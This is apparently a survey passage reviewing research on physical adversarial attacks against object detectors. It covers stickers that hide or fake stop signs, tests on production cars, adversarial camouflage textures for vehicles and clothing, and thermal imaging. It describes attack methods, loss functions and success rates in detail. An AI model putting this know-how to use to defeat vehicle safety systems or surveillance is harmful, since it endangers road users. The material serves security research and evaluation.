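Two papers from December 2017 reported patterns of that kind. The RP2 group published *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the sceptics, fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO with physical signs, although they needed large changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes the effect as mislabelling, because the detector still located the sign but labelled it as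 something else, such as a vase.

### RP2 and ShapeShifter against detectors

The full detector version of RP2 followed in 2018. Using YOLOv2 as the known model, Eykholt and colleagues designed a poster that covers the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers for its top and bottom. They filmed each one starting from 30 feet away and stopping when the sign left the picture. They then ran the same kind of test on Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

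| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was out of frame, probably because a sticker was out of frame too, whereas some of a poster's pattern always stayed in view. Both stickers and posters failed in poor light, from far away and at sharp angles, where the camera recorded the sign's shape and colour but not the pattern's details.

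The researchers report no miss rate for an unaltered sign, so the attack may not have caused all of the misses. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, because its detection threshold was much higher than YOLOv2's. The researchers set YOLOv2's threshold below the default, which made the attack harder.

The researchers also tried an appearing attack, putting several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall. YOLOv2 reported nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers had spent much less time on this attack and expected that others could improve it.

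Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN with its weights. Because its first stage may propose many overlapping regions for one sign, the attack has to change the label in all of them. ShapeShifter therefore minimises the average label error over the $m$ proposed regions $r_i$, relative to the wanted label $y'$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(F(x_{r_i}),\, y'\big)$$

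where $x_{r_i}$ is the part of the image inside region $r_i$ and $F$ is the second-stage classifier. The detector discards overlapping proposals in a step that has no useful gradient. At each round, the program lets the detector choose its regions, treats them as fixed, and changes the pattern to alter their labels. It averages over simulated distances, rotations and backgrounds as well. The attack changes only the red part of the sign, so people can still read the white lettering.

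For the road test, Chen and colleagues put each altered sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards them from about 200 feet away. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

| Wanted label | Frames | Altered sign detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

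The first two patterns made the detector mislabel the sign in fewer than half of the frames, but all three hid the sign in nearly every frame, so a majority vote across frames would not have protected the car. Lu and colleagues were therefore wrong to expect distance to protect a detector that the attacker knows.

The patterns had to be obvious to achieve this. In indoor photographs, the strong "person" pattern produced its label from 87% of the camera positions, and a fainter version did so from 13%. The attack also transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of each strong pattern through seven of them. With the untargeted pattern, six of the seven found a stop sign in every photograph. The "person" pattern transferred better, but four of the seven still found the sign in at least 11 of the 15 photographs.

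Both studies tested models trained on COCO, not detectors from real cars. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the stop sign is the only road sign such a model can detect. Chen and colleagues conceded that a safety system would probably not need to recognise sports balls.

### Tests on cars on sale

A commercial car is a black box to an attacker, who can see which sign appears on the dashboard but not the scores behind it. The attacker therefore has to develop the pattern on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the car.

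Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked a production car's sign recognition system with altered speed-limit signs, because most commercial systems at the time recognised no other signs. They trained surrogate classifiers on German speed signs and optimised patterns to change the predicted speed limit. They used only shades of grey, which look like dirt or sun damage on a black and white sign. At first they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, so they built a process for making and checking many of them. They report that the signs consistently fooled the car's system in drive-by tests.

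That result showed that an attack on a commercial system was possible, but testing one car cannot show how common the weakness is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four vehicle models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The paper calls the cars C1 to C4 and does not reveal which is which.

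The researchers used the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: SIB (Zhao et al., 2019), FTE (Jia et al., 2022) and the detector version of RP2. They left out SysAdv, from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), because it had not been shown to transfer. That study, by several of the same researchers, had already shifted attention from the detector's output to how hiding attacks affect the driving system as a whole.

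None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On known models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB was 24 points better than the original. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain their failures on the cars, although a rebuilt attack that matches the original on a known model may still transfer differently.

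They designed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They put the signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove each car past every pattern three times. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gives five functions to attack and 30 combinations in all. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign but as it passes a speed-limit sign, because these cars show a new limit only once they are halfway past the sign.

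| Car | Sign | Attack and surrogate combinations | Combinations that worked | Remembers a detected sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, so the success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. The two combinations that worked were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5. Both made C2 miss the stop sign in all three runs. C2 recognised the speed-limit sign under every attack.

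The original transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, at 18.9%, but was one of the two attacks that succeeded. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and failed on all four cars here, although its designers had reported success on an unnamed commercial car. Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's manufacturer may have tuned its stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms, or may not have adopted newer models. They could not check either explanation from outside the system.

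The two averages are also calculated differently, the 51.6% largely from individual frames or short stretches of road and the 6.67% from whole approaches to a sign. An attack could fool a car's detector in half of the frames and still score zero by the stricter, whole-approach measure.

### Spatial memorisation

The difference between frames and approaches matters because three of the four cars, once they had detected a sign, kept it in memory until they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

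The researchers found this by parking a car in front of a sign, showing the sign for one or three seconds and then hiding it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically drops an object within three seconds of losing it.

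A car that takes a majority vote has to detect the sign in most of its recent frames, but for a car with spatial memorisation, one detection anywhere on the approach can be enough. A hiding attack on such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 90% probability of succeeding at each, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed at all ten, which has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An appearing attack fails only if all ten attempts fail, which has a probability of $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Even an appearing attack with a 10% probability of succeeding at each chance would succeed on about 65% of approaches.

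Independence is only an illustrative assumption here. The same print in the same light tends to work or fail several times in a row. If it always worked at all ten moments or at none, both attacks would succeed on 90% of approaches.

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - g_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

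Here $d$ is the distance from which the detector normally finds the sign, divided into $n$ equal stretches. The hiding attack succeeds in a share $f_i$ of the frames in stretch $i$, and the appearing attack in a share $g_i$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise it, or $d/(nvt)$ in each stretch. Like the example with ten moments, the formulas treat these chances as independent and multiply their probabilities.

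For instance, a car that travels at 10 metres per second, can see a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to memorise it has six chances to do so, one every 5 metres. In a physical test on YOLOv2, RP2 hid a stop sign in 100%, 99.9%, 65.4%, 23.8%, 10.0% and 41.8% of frames over six successive 5-metre stretches as the camera approached. The average is 56.8%, but the product, which estimates the chance of hiding the sign all six times, is only 0.65%.

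Wang and colleagues averaged SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second. They did this for a detector the attacker knows and, to measure transfer, for six others.

| Attack | Known detector: frames hidden | Known detector: SysHA | Six other detectors: frames hidden | Six other detectors: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
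| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA scores on unfamiliar detectors than on the ones they were designed for, although they hide the sign in fewer frames. This is probably because the score multiplies results from different stretches of distance, so one weak stretch lowers it sharply. On the detector it was designed for, FTE hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. An attacker who wants to defeat this kind of memory should therefore improve the weakest stretch, even if that lowers the average.

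The metric moves in the other direction for appearing attacks. On a known detector, SIB's appearing attack succeeded in about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but SysAA was 87.6% and SysHA was 45.1%. On the six other detectors, SysAA was 64.2% and SysHA was 12.4%. From these figures, false signs seem to be a more serious threat than hidden signs to cars with spatial memorisation. But the figures come from research models, and Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the cars.

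It is not known whether a car keeps its first reading of a speed-limit sign or replaces it with later ones, and this affects mislabelling attacks such as the altered speed limits that Morgulis and colleagues made. If the car keeps its first reading, the pattern has to work from far away. If later readings replace it, the speed limit the car shows depends on what it reads in the last stretch before the sign.

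### How far the results on four cars reach

The experiment is good evidence that attacks from published research could reliably defeat the stop-sign function of at least one recent car, without any access to its software. It is also good evidence that an attack that works on research models, or on a single car, does not necessarily work on cars in general.

It is much weaker evidence that memorisation is why most attacks failed. Wang and colleagues call memorisation a potential major factor, but it can't explain why C1, the only car without it, resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The patterns may have failed to transfer to the detectors in these cars, though memorisation would make a weak attack even weaker.

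The claim about coverage is also overstated. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the sales of five brands, but they tested only four and added the fifth to conceal which ones. The four tested brands account for between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand was added. Even that range holds only if every model a brand sells has the same recognition system as the model tested.

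Three runs per combination are enough to identify an attack that nearly always works, but they can miss one that works only occasionally. An attack with a 30% success rate would fail all three runs about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would change little, because each approach already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. They also wanted to finish each car's tests before the light changed.

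The low speed probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 mph, the limit on the parking roof, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding in each second, SysHA gives a success rate of about 9% at 5 mph and 67% at 30 mph. Some combinations that failed on the roof might therefore work at higher speeds on a road, although the extra motion blur could weaken the pattern.

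The 6.67% also doesn't measure a determined attacker's chance of success, because each combination used a single pattern that the researchers did not adjust after seeing how the car reacted. An attacker who rented a C2 and tried all six stop-sign patterns would have found two that worked every time. Morgulis and colleagues worked more like a patient attacker, making many signs and checking which ones transferred.

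The tests measured what the car displayed to its driver, not braking or collisions. A driver who is paying attention would still see the stop sign and brake. The danger is greater if the car reacts to signs by itself or the driver relies on the display.

### Easier ways to remove a sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone would use such stickers. Covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it over takes less skill than RP2 and works on every car. Self-driving cars must handle missing stop signs safely even without an attacker, because some signs blow down or were never installed.

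This is a good argument against treating sign stickers as a special danger to self-driving cars, and Wang and colleagues' results strengthen it, since a bag over the sign would have worked on all four cars. The one advantage of stickers is that human drivers can still read the sign. A missing sign is likely to attract a repair crew, while a sign that looks vandalised may stay up for months and affect only the cars whose software it fools. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) objects, however, that the attacker has to alter every sign individually and that anyone who inspects one can see the change.

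The same comparison applies to false signs. Anyone can hold up a copy of a real stop sign, and a car with spatial memorisation may need to see it for only a second. An adversarial pattern is worth the extra effort only if the attacker needs to keep people nearby from recognising it as a stop sign.

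## Camouflage for vehicles and clothing

A flat pattern can work on a road sign because the sign faces the drivers it is meant for. But a camera may see a car from the front, the side or above, and the attacker seldom knows which. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *ACTIVE* that a patch covers only a flat part of the car and can fail when the viewing angle changes. A patch one metre wide on a door looks half a metre wide from 60 degrees off a straight-on view, and a camera directly in front of the car can't see it. That camera still sees a normal bonnet and roof, which may be enough for the detector to find the car.

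Camouflage covers the whole surface, so every view contains some of the pattern. It is harder to design than a patch because it has to follow curved panels, leave gaps for windows and wheels, and work under reflections. Most of the research concerns vehicles, which keep their shape. Patterns on clothing must also work when the fabric folds and stretches as the wearer moves.

### Optimising a texture over a whole car

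The attacker starts with a 3D model of the car and a texture, the image that wraps around it. A renderer is a program that calculates how the textured car would look to a camera in a given place. The attacker then searches for the texture $\eta$ that does best on average:

$$\eta^* = \arg\min_{\eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{v,\,c}\big[L_{adv}(R(v, \eta, c); \Theta)\big]$$

Here $R$ renders vehicle $v$ with texture $\eta$ under conditions $c$, such as camera position and lighting. This is expectation over transformation with a renderer as the main transformation, as in the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle".

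In each round, the program renders the car from several viewpoints and runs the detector on the images. It calculates how each pixel affects the detector's score, then carries those gradients back through the renderer to the texture. A spot on the left door might fill 40 pixels in a view from the left, so its gradient combines the effects of all 40, but it gets no gradient from a view from the right, where it is hidden. Using many viewpoints keeps the optimisation from improving one side of the car and neglecting the rest.

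Tracing gradients from the image back to the texture requires a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how each pixel would change if a colour in the texture changed. Ordinary graphics engines produce realistic images but not these derivatives. CAMOU, from 2018, trained a clone network to imitate the rendering and detection together and used it to get approximate gradients. Another early attack, Enlarge-and-Repeat (ER), used a genetic algorithm, which tries many patterns and makes new ones from the best. Such methods suit coarse patterns, since even a texture of 16 × 16 coloured squares has 768 colour values, and testing a small change to each one would take 768 extra renderings per viewpoint.

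UPC optimised separate patches against Faster R-CNN instead of rendering the whole car, and used image transformations to imitate curved or flexible surfaces. When Suryanto and colleagues put these patches on the bonnet, doors, roof and back of simulated cars, the patches had little effect on most detectors.

Later methods use real gradients. DAS and FCA use a differentiable renderer for 3D meshes that leaves out shadows and reflections. DTA instead trains a neural network to imitate a realistic graphics engine, which gives the attacker both the lighting effects and the gradients. RAUCA, from 2024, also uses a neural renderer and aims to place the texture on the car more accurately and to reproduce weather as well as lighting.

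Suryanto and colleagues tested how much this realism matters, using textures designed to fool YOLOv3. They measured the detector's average precision (AP) for cars first in each attack's own images, then with the textures fully rendered in the game engine Unreal Engine 4. An unaltered car scored 99.6.

| Attack | AP in the attack's own images | AP in Unreal Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.6 | 96.1 |
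| FCA | 52.1 | 92.3 |
| DTA | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| ACTIVE | 1.3 | 7.3 |

FCA lost nearly all its effect. Reflections on the car's metallic surface, which FCA's renderer had not accounted for, hid much of the pattern. The comparison is not neutral, because it comes from the group that designed DTA and ACTIVE, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

### UV maps and repeated patterns

The attacker also has to decide how to fit the flat texture to the car. A UV map assigns every point on the car's surface a position in the texture, so the attacker can put one pattern on the bonnet and another on the doors. But each map is specific to one 3D model, so a texture made for an Audi doesn't fit a Jeep. FCA and DAS both have this limitation. Anyone painting the design on a real car would also have to line up each part with the right panel.

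A repeated texture tiles one small pattern over the whole surface. Unreal Engine calls this a world-aligned texture because the position of each tile depends on world coordinates rather than the car's UV map. The same pattern can cover any vehicle, and if something blocks part of the car, other copies stay visible. However, the attacker can't adapt the pattern to each panel.

ACTIVE repeats its texture by triplanar mapping. It uses a depth image to compute the position of each visible point and the direction the surface faces there. It then projects the pattern onto that point along whichever of three axes is closest to that direction: front to back, side to side or top to bottom. For example, it projects the pattern onto the roof from above and onto the doors from the side.

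Triplanar mapping works well on flat panels but distorts the pattern on sloping ones. On a surface tilted 45 degrees from the projection direction, the pattern stretches by a factor of $1/\cos 45°$, or about 1.4. A visible break can also appear where the projection switches axes. DTA used a simpler projection that fitted curved bodywork less accurately. In the ACTIVE experiments, replacing only that projection with triplanar mapping lowered YOLOv3's AP from 60.5 to 48.2, so the fit of the texture matters as well as the lighting.

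### ACTIVE in detail

ACTIVE's renderer is a neural network trained on images of cars from CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine. From an image of a plain grey car, the network learns how the scene changes the colour of each part. Roughly, it multiplies the texture colour by one value and adds another. If a point has a texture brightness of 0.8, a shadow halves it, and a reflection adds 0.1, the pixel has a brightness of 0.5. Changing the texture by 0.2 would then change the pixel by 0.1, and the attacker needs this kind of relationship to compute gradients.

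The attack loss considers every box that overlaps the car with an intersection over union above 0.5. If $s_b$ is the confidence of box $b$, whatever its class, the loss is

$$L_{atk} = -\log\big(1 - \max_b s_b\big)$$

which is 2.3 for a score of 0.9 and 0.36 for a score of 0.3. Many earlier attacks lowered only the score for "car", but this loss also penalises a box labelled "truck".

Two further terms affect the appearance. One is the usual smoothness term, which penalises abrupt colour changes. The other is the non-printability score, with the most common background colours in place of the printable ones. YOLOv3's AP fell to 20.2 with the smoothness term alone, but only to 28.2 with the background colours added, so blending in made the attack less effective. Even with those colours, Suryanto and colleagues describe the result as abstract, somewhat like graffiti.

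They optimised the texture against YOLOv3 alone, using 15,000 simulated images of five cars, with the camera at 12 angles around each car. They then tested it on five other cars in a different setting. For each texture, they rendered 14,400 images from all sides, at distances of 5 to 15 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees above the car. The table shows AP for cars at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

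| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv7 | Dynamic R-CNN | Deformable DETR | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0 | 92.5 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| Random pattern | 66.9 | 85.7 | 69.6 | 47.8 | 78.4 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 60.7 | 69.6 | 55.7 | 49.9 | 67.5 |
| CAMOU | 60.2 | 82.7 | 63.8 | 33.3 | 68.8 |
| DTA | 32.2 | 59.4 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 56.1 |
| ACTIVE | 22.6 | 41.6 | 30.4 | 14.7 | 51.5 |

ACTIVE had the largest effect on all five detectors, including two transformers, but a good part of that effect arises because a car in any unusual pattern is harder to recognise. Ordinary camouflage, not optimised against any detector, lowered YOLOv7's score by 23 points, compared with 51 for ACTIVE. Ordinary camouflage also had a larger effect than CAMOU on three of the five detectors.

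The ACTIVE texture also transferred to trucks and buses, and to segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. One such model correctly labelled 90.7% of an ordinary car's pixels but 17.5% when the car had the ACTIVE texture. The camera's distance from the car had relatively little effect compared with its height above the car.

For the physical test, Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3 cars at one-tenth scale and put the camouflage on one. YOLOv3's AP was 90.8 for the plain car and 8.8 for the camouflaged one. For YOLOv7, which the attack had not targeted, the figures were 95.0 and 48.8. The YOLOv7 result is close to the simulated one, which is an encouraging sign that the simulator is realistic. The test did not include a car with a random pattern, so it can't show how much of the drop came from optimising the camouflage.

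### Moving the features towards an empty road

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025) attacks the encoder as well as the detector's final output. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its contents. PhyCamo compares three images: the camouflaged car on a road, the ordinary car in the same place, and the road without a car. It optimises the camouflage to move the camouflaged car's embedding away from the ordinary car's and towards the empty road's. This is contrastive learning, which changes a model or an image according to which examples it should and should not resemble.

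If $a$, $n$ and $r$ are the embeddings of the camouflaged car, the normal car and the empty road, a loss that does this is

$$L_{emb} = \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(a, n)/\tau\big) - \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(a, r)/\tau\big)$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts. The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would make the camouflaged car look more like a normal one if the program minimised it. Since this contradicts the written description, it is probably a misprint.

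PhyCamo also varies its training images. It changes the brightness and imitates a more distant camera by shrinking a picture and using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill in the new border. It also randomly alters images before they reach the encoder, which is meant to keep the texture from relying on quirks of one model.

In digital tests, a PhyCamo texture designed on YOLOv3 succeeded 96.7% of the time against that detector and 77.6% of the time against YOLOv5, where the best competing method reached 56.7%. Transfer depended heavily on the detector used to design the texture. A texture designed on RetinaNet succeeded against YOLOv5 only 20.2% of the time.

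Zhang and colleagues then wrapped textures designed on YOLOv3 around a 1:64-scale model Audi, less than 8 cm long. PhyCamo's success rates were 75.2% on YOLOv3 and 75.1% on Faster R-CNN in the paper's results table, but 90.3% and 80.7% in its text, with no explanation for the difference. ACTIVE's success rates on the same detectors were 52.5% and 60.5%.

This is not strong evidence that PhyCamo is better than ACTIVE as originally designed. To compare the loss functions alone, Zhang and colleagues replaced ACTIVE's renderer with the simpler mesh renderer that FCA uses. That removes a major part of the method, since realistic lighting was one reason ACTIVE did well in Unreal Engine. They also acknowledge that PhyCamo can't handle the blur that comes with changes in distance.

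### Clothing that folds

A 3D model of a car covers all its viewpoints, but a person also bends, turns and raises their arms. Attacks on clothing differ mainly in how they account for these movements.

AdvTshirt, from 2020, models how a real shirt deforms. It tracks the squares of a checkerboard pattern in videos of a moving person wearing the shirt, then bends the adversarial pattern in the same way. It does this with a thin-plate spline, which moves chosen points to new positions and bends the area between them as smoothly as possible. This captures the folds in the videos but not necessarily those of other movements, and a pattern on the chest still has to face the camera.

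AdvTexture (2022) is a pattern that covers the whole garment. Its opposite edges join, so it can repeat over any length of cloth. The method optimises random crops of the pattern, so any visible piece should work whichever way the wearer turns. Like a repeated texture on a car, this reduces the need to predict which part the camera will see.

AdvCaT (2023) represents clothing more accurately by using 3D models of people and clothes and simulating distortions of the fabric. It also restricts the texture to blotches in a few colours, which gives the attacker less freedom in the pattern but makes the clothes look like ordinary military camouflage.

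UV-Attack (2025) uses a neural 3D model of a moving person. The model maps each pixel to a position on the clothing texture, so the attacker can change the texture without retraining the model. The attack can also generate unfilmed poses and average the loss over them, which extends expectation over transformation from camera angles to body positions. It still depends on how realistically the model moves, and loose clothing doesn't always follow the body.

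### A common test in the simulator

Each of these papers uses its own scenes, cameras and detectors, so their results are hard to compare. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 23 physical attacks in CARLA. In each scene, they rendered the same vehicle, person or sign with different patterns while keeping the weather, light and camera position fixed. The main tests covered ten weather conditions, eight directions around the object, two camera heights and five distances. Including several further tests of individual conditions, they ran 8,256 evaluations across 48 detectors.

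ACTIVE was the strongest attack on vehicles overall. Lian and colleagues report success rates above 70% on some detectors, but the highest rate calculated from their recall figures is about 69%, on DETR. A random pattern reached 56% on the same detector. CAMOU, the oldest of the vehicle attacks, did better than ACTIVE on about ten of the 48 detectors. 3D²Fool, which was designed to fool depth estimation rather than detection, often did worse than the random pattern.

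Attacks on people were much weaker. The table gives the median success rate of some clothing and patch attacks across the 48 detectors.

| Attack on people | Median success rate |
|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 7% |
| "Invisibility cloak" | 5% |
| *DAP* | 5% |
| AdvTshirt | 3% |
| AdvCaT | 0% |

These rates measure transfer to detectors that the designers mostly did not target, so they are consistent with high success rates on a known model. On some detectors the success rate was negative, meaning the pattern made people easier to detect.

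Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle attacks do better because their designers accounted for 3D space, while most attacks on people are flat patches. But AdvCaT also used 3D modelling and had a median of zero. In one test, which suggests that coverage matters, CornerNet detected 87% of ordinary people, 81% of those with AdvTexture on the front only and 74% of those with it all over. The images used to optimise the textures may matter more. ACTIVE's designers used images from CARLA, the same simulator as the benchmark, while AdvTexture's designers used real photographs of pedestrians.

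The attacks on road signs had little effect too. None lowered any detector's recall by more than eight percentage points.

### Recall, precision and the detectors that held up

Lian and colleagues argue that recall should be the main measure because it directly shows how many real objects an attack has hidden. Precision also depends on false boxes, which don't matter to someone who only wants to hide a car. They rate EfficientNet, the YOLO models, RTMDet and the transformer DDQ as the most robust detectors by recall.

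The paper also reports average precision, which leads to a different conclusion for some of these models. The table gives both measures as percentages for vehicles under all the main test conditions.

| Detector | Recall: unaltered | Recall: random pattern | Recall: ACTIVE | AP: unaltered | AP: random pattern | AP: ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
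| DETR | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| DAB-DETR | 98.0 | 90.9 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 39.1 | 19.4 |
| DDQ | 98.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 80.9 | 55.0 | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet | 97.7 | 97.4 | 91.2 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 50.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 |

DDQ seems almost immune by recall but loses nearly half its average precision. The gap between the two measures is even larger for DAB-DETR, an improved version of DETR, probably because recall here includes boxes with very low confidence. Lian and colleagues describe the 0.5 threshold in their scores as a confidence threshold, but in standard usage it is the required overlap with the true box. If 0.5 is the overlap here too, a box with a confidence of 0.05 counts as a detection, although most operators would discard it.

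The argument for recall is sound if the test uses the confidence threshold of the system under attack, as Thys and colleagues did when they counted a surveillance system's missed alarms. Without that threshold, high recall doesn't show that a detector would work in practice. The YOLO models are a safer choice than DDQ on this evidence, since they perform fairly well by both measures. Even against them, ACTIVE did only slightly more damage than a random pattern.

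That result depends on the camera's height. Lian and colleagues also ran smaller tests of 100 images each, varying one condition at a time. When they varied the vertical viewing angle, ACTIVE lowered YOLOv8's recall from 100% to 64%, compared with 92% for the random pattern. YOLOv5's recall fell to 74%, while the random pattern had no effect on it. DDQ's recall stayed at 100%. The main tests used only two camera heights, so they may understate the danger to cameras on drones or tall poles.

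### How far simulation can be trusted

Simulation makes a fair comparison possible because a simulator can put eight differently painted cars through the same rain at the same moment, thousands of times, which nobody can do with real cars. Simulated results are also repeatable. When Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and long distances, their scores for ACTIVE, DTA and CAMOU came within two points of those in the ACTIVE paper.

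They attribute the weaker results in the full benchmark partly to these harder conditions. The YOLOv7 results fit this explanation, since its AP under ACTIVE was 41 in the easier test and 76.2 in the full one. But the AP of PVT, a transformer-based detector, was 51 in the easier test and 35.5 in the full one, so the attack apparently became stronger despite the bad weather. The full benchmark used a smaller version of PVT than the ACTIVE experiments did, which may explain the difference.

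Agreement between two tests in CARLA also doesn't rule out errors in the simulator itself. To show how realistic CARLA is, Lian and colleagues invite readers to pick out the simulated pictures in a set where every picture is simulated. But an image that looks real to a person may still be unusual for a detector. The original DETR, for instance, missed a quarter of the unaltered cars, possibly because it handles simulated scenes badly.

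The simulated car also has a perfect paint job. A real car needs a printed wrap or paint, with limited colours, seams between panels, dirt and scratches. Scale models test the printing and the camera. A one-tenth scale model one metre from the camera appears about the same size as a real car ten metres away, but the test doesn't reproduce fog on the road or the blur of a car at speed. Neither the ACTIVE nor the PhyCamo experiments included a full-sized car.

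These tests also score each image separately, but a camera usually films a vehicle for several seconds. If the system stores detections, as some cars do with road signs, a failure of the camouflage at one angle may be enough to reveal the vehicle.

### Who could use it

A camouflage attacker controls the object's whole surface, usually because they own it. They don't need access to the camera and don't know where it will be. They can design the texture with full knowledge of a public model, but fooling an unknown camera's model depends on the texture transferring to it. People already paint cars in strange ways, so an odd pattern may not look suspicious, and Suryanto and colleagues warn that painting a car with an adversarial texture may be legal. The attacker therefore has more freedom in choosing the pattern than someone altering a stop sign.

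On an ordinary road, the attack could mainly endanger the attacker, since a following car that fails to detect the painted one may drive into it. The attack makes more sense against surveillance, especially from the air. The research reflects this, as South Korea's Agency for Defense Development funded ACTIVE, and Zhang and colleagues also tested PhyCamo on simulated tanks. For a parked vehicle, a tarpaulin or camouflage net is cheaper and also hides it from people. A driver can't use either on the move, so an adversarial texture is most clearly useful when the vehicle has to keep moving and software, rather than a person, analyzes the images.

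## Heat patterns against thermal cameras

An adversarial texture that hides a car from ordinary cameras may do nothing against a thermal camera, which records heat instead of colour. Thermal cameras work in complete darkness, so security systems use them at night, and some companies that develop self-driving cars use them as an extra input. To fool a detector that uses thermal images, an attacker has to control how warm a surface looks.

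### What a thermal camera measures

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and more of it as it gets warmer. A thermal camera turns this radiation into a grey image, usually with warmer surfaces brighter. The wavelengths are more than ten times longer than those of visible light. Near-infrared lasers and lamps are different because they emit shorter wavelengths that ordinary cameras can record.

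The radiation that leaves a surface is partly its own and partly a reflection of its surroundings. Emissivity, $\varepsilon$, is the amount a surface emits compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects the remaining share, $1 - \varepsilon$. If the surface has temperature $T$ and the surroundings have temperature $T_s$, both in kelvin, it looks to the camera like a perfect emitter at

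$$T_{app} = \big[\varepsilon T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,T_s^4\big]^{1/4}$$

The fourth powers come from the Stefan–Boltzmann law for total radiation. Real cameras record only a band of wavelengths, so the formula is approximate.

A surface at 310 K (37 °C) that faces surroundings at 270 K (−3 °C) appears to a thermal camera to be at about 308 K if its emissivity is 0.95, which is typical of skin and cloth. If its emissivity is 0.1, which is typical of bare aluminium, it appears to be at about 275 K, because most of the radiation reaching the camera comes from the cold surroundings and is reflected off the surface.

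Printed ink barely shows in a thermal image because it takes on the temperature of the cloth or paper beneath it, and most inks have a similarly high emissivity. On the surface in the example, two inks with emissivities of 0.95 and 0.90 would appear less than 2 K apart, whatever their colours, while cloth and aluminium would appear 33 K apart.

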